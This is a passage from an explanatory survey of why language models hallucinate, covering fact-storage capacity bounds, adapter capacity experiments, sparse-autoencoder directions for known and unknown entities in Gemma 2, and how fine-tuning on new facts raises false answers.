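log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1) ≤ r, with h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

With ten possible answers, storing a fact without error takes 3.32 bits, so 160 bits can hold 48 facts. The table shows the minimum error rates, in percent, for 5,000 questions and a memory of 160 bits.

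| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Error on seen facts | Error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 89.1 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3 | 87.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7 | 85.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1 | 83.1 |

Training on more facts makes a model recall each one less reliably but still lowers its overall error rate. Storing a little about every fact also leads to fewer errors than storing a few facts exactly. A learner that kept 48 of 500 facts and guessed the rest would get 81% of the 500 wrong, compared with 65.3% in the table.

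Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in language models by training adapters of three sizes for Qwen3-8B on facts that each linked a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. Each fact appeared in two wordings over ten passes. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers to direct questions about the training facts. Guessing would give 90%.

| Facts in training | Smallest adapter (rank 4) | Medium (rank 16) | Largest (rank 64) |
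|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 2,048 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 8,192 | 70.4 | 38.2 | 10.5 |
| 28,672 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 71.2 |

With 2,048 facts, rewording the questions raised a 32-billion-parameter model's error rate from 5.2% to 19.6%. On names it had never seen, the model was wrong 90.1% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. Facts that followed from one another were easier to store. The error rate on 8,192 questions was 9.1% when 820 independent facts determined the answers, compared with 44.7% when every answer was independent.

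These tests show that facts compete for space in an adapter, but they probably don't show that the adapters reached the theoretical limit. Based on Qwen3-8B's dimensions, the smallest adapter should have about 3 million weights, while 8,192 random digits contain only about 27,000 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of one or two bits per parameter, which is far more than these digits require. They trained their models on each fact at least 100 times, compared with 20 here, so short training and interference between similar names are more likely causes than a lack of capacity. Wang and colleagues treat adapter size as only a rough stand-in for B. A wrong answer about a fact seen in training can also be a failure to recall it.

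### Recognising a subject

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal sign of whether it has learned about the subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a sign in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then examined the vector at the last token of each name using sparse autoencoders, which approximate an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

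Some directions were active almost only for known subjects, and others almost only for unknown ones. The best of them worked for all four kinds of subject and were in the middle layers. The "unknown" direction was active for the invented player Wilson Brown and for the film title "20 Angry Men", an altered form of "12 Angry Men". "Unknown" directions were also active more often for songs released after the models' training.

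To test whether these directions affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the residual stream of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. The unaltered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the "known" direction was added. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vectors, a drastic change, though the experiment included random directions for comparison. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

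The directions were found in the base model but also controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that the base model had already developed the signal by learning to predict text, and that later training linked it to refusing. The signal also affects recall. Attention heads that carry a subject's attributes to the end of the prompt attended less to unknown names, and adding the "unknown" direction made them attend less even to known names. A false "unknown" signal could therefore block recall of a stored fact.

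Lindsey and colleagues reported related features in Anthropic's Claude in 2025. According to Sify's *AI Hallucinations Are a Lie*, the researchers suppressed Claude's refusal pathway and activated its "known entity" features for a fictional person, Michael Batkin. Claude then confidently made up an answer about him.

The same failure could happen without intervention when a model recognises a subject but hasn't learned the fact in question. For example, a model may have learned a great deal about Oasis but nothing about the band's first gig. A signal that only tracks whether the name is familiar would make the model more likely to answer, and it would have to guess the venue.

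Ferrando and colleagues also found a direction that gives more information about the particular question. It is active just before the answer in an earlier Gemma chat model, and in ordinary text it activates on phrases such as "remains under investigation". Given one right and one wrong answer, it would identify the wrong one 73.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is useful, but too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding when a model should decline to answer.

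### Fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know may weaken the link between recognising a subject and answering. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions without documents and varied the share of examples that contained new facts. The models learned these examples much more slowly than those that matched what they already knew. As they learned them, their tendency to give false answers rose linearly. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as hallucinations first falling and then rising, so stopping training early could avoid some of the rise.

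One explanation is that each new fact trains the model to give a specific answer to an unfamiliar question. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites as evidence Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions much like the responses to unfamiliar questions in their fine-tuning examples. Another explanation is interference. Sun and colleagues (2025), cited in the same paper, found that learning a new fact makes its answer more likely even in unrelated contexts. The formula for a single weight update gives this result when two contexts have similar vectors.

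Interference should make a model repeat answers from the new facts where they don't belong, while a habit of answering should make it invent a wide range of plausible answers. Both could contribute to the mistakes, as could damage to older associations, which Zucchet and colleagues observed when they fine-tuned small models on facts about new people.

Later work supports the link between new facts and errors but does not settle how far it extends. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* argues that earlier studies mostly used question answering and mixed several types of knowledge in training, so it is hard to tell which types cause the errors and whether other tasks are affected too.

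If the habit explanation is right, the choice of examples matters more than the amount of fine-tuning. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes research in which fine-tuning on facts that a model could probably already recall gave better test accuracy and less overfitting than fine-tuning on all the data. Developers can also add examples in which the right response to an unfamiliar question is a refusal. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google reported that adding such data to Gemma 2's training improved its scores for factual accuracy.
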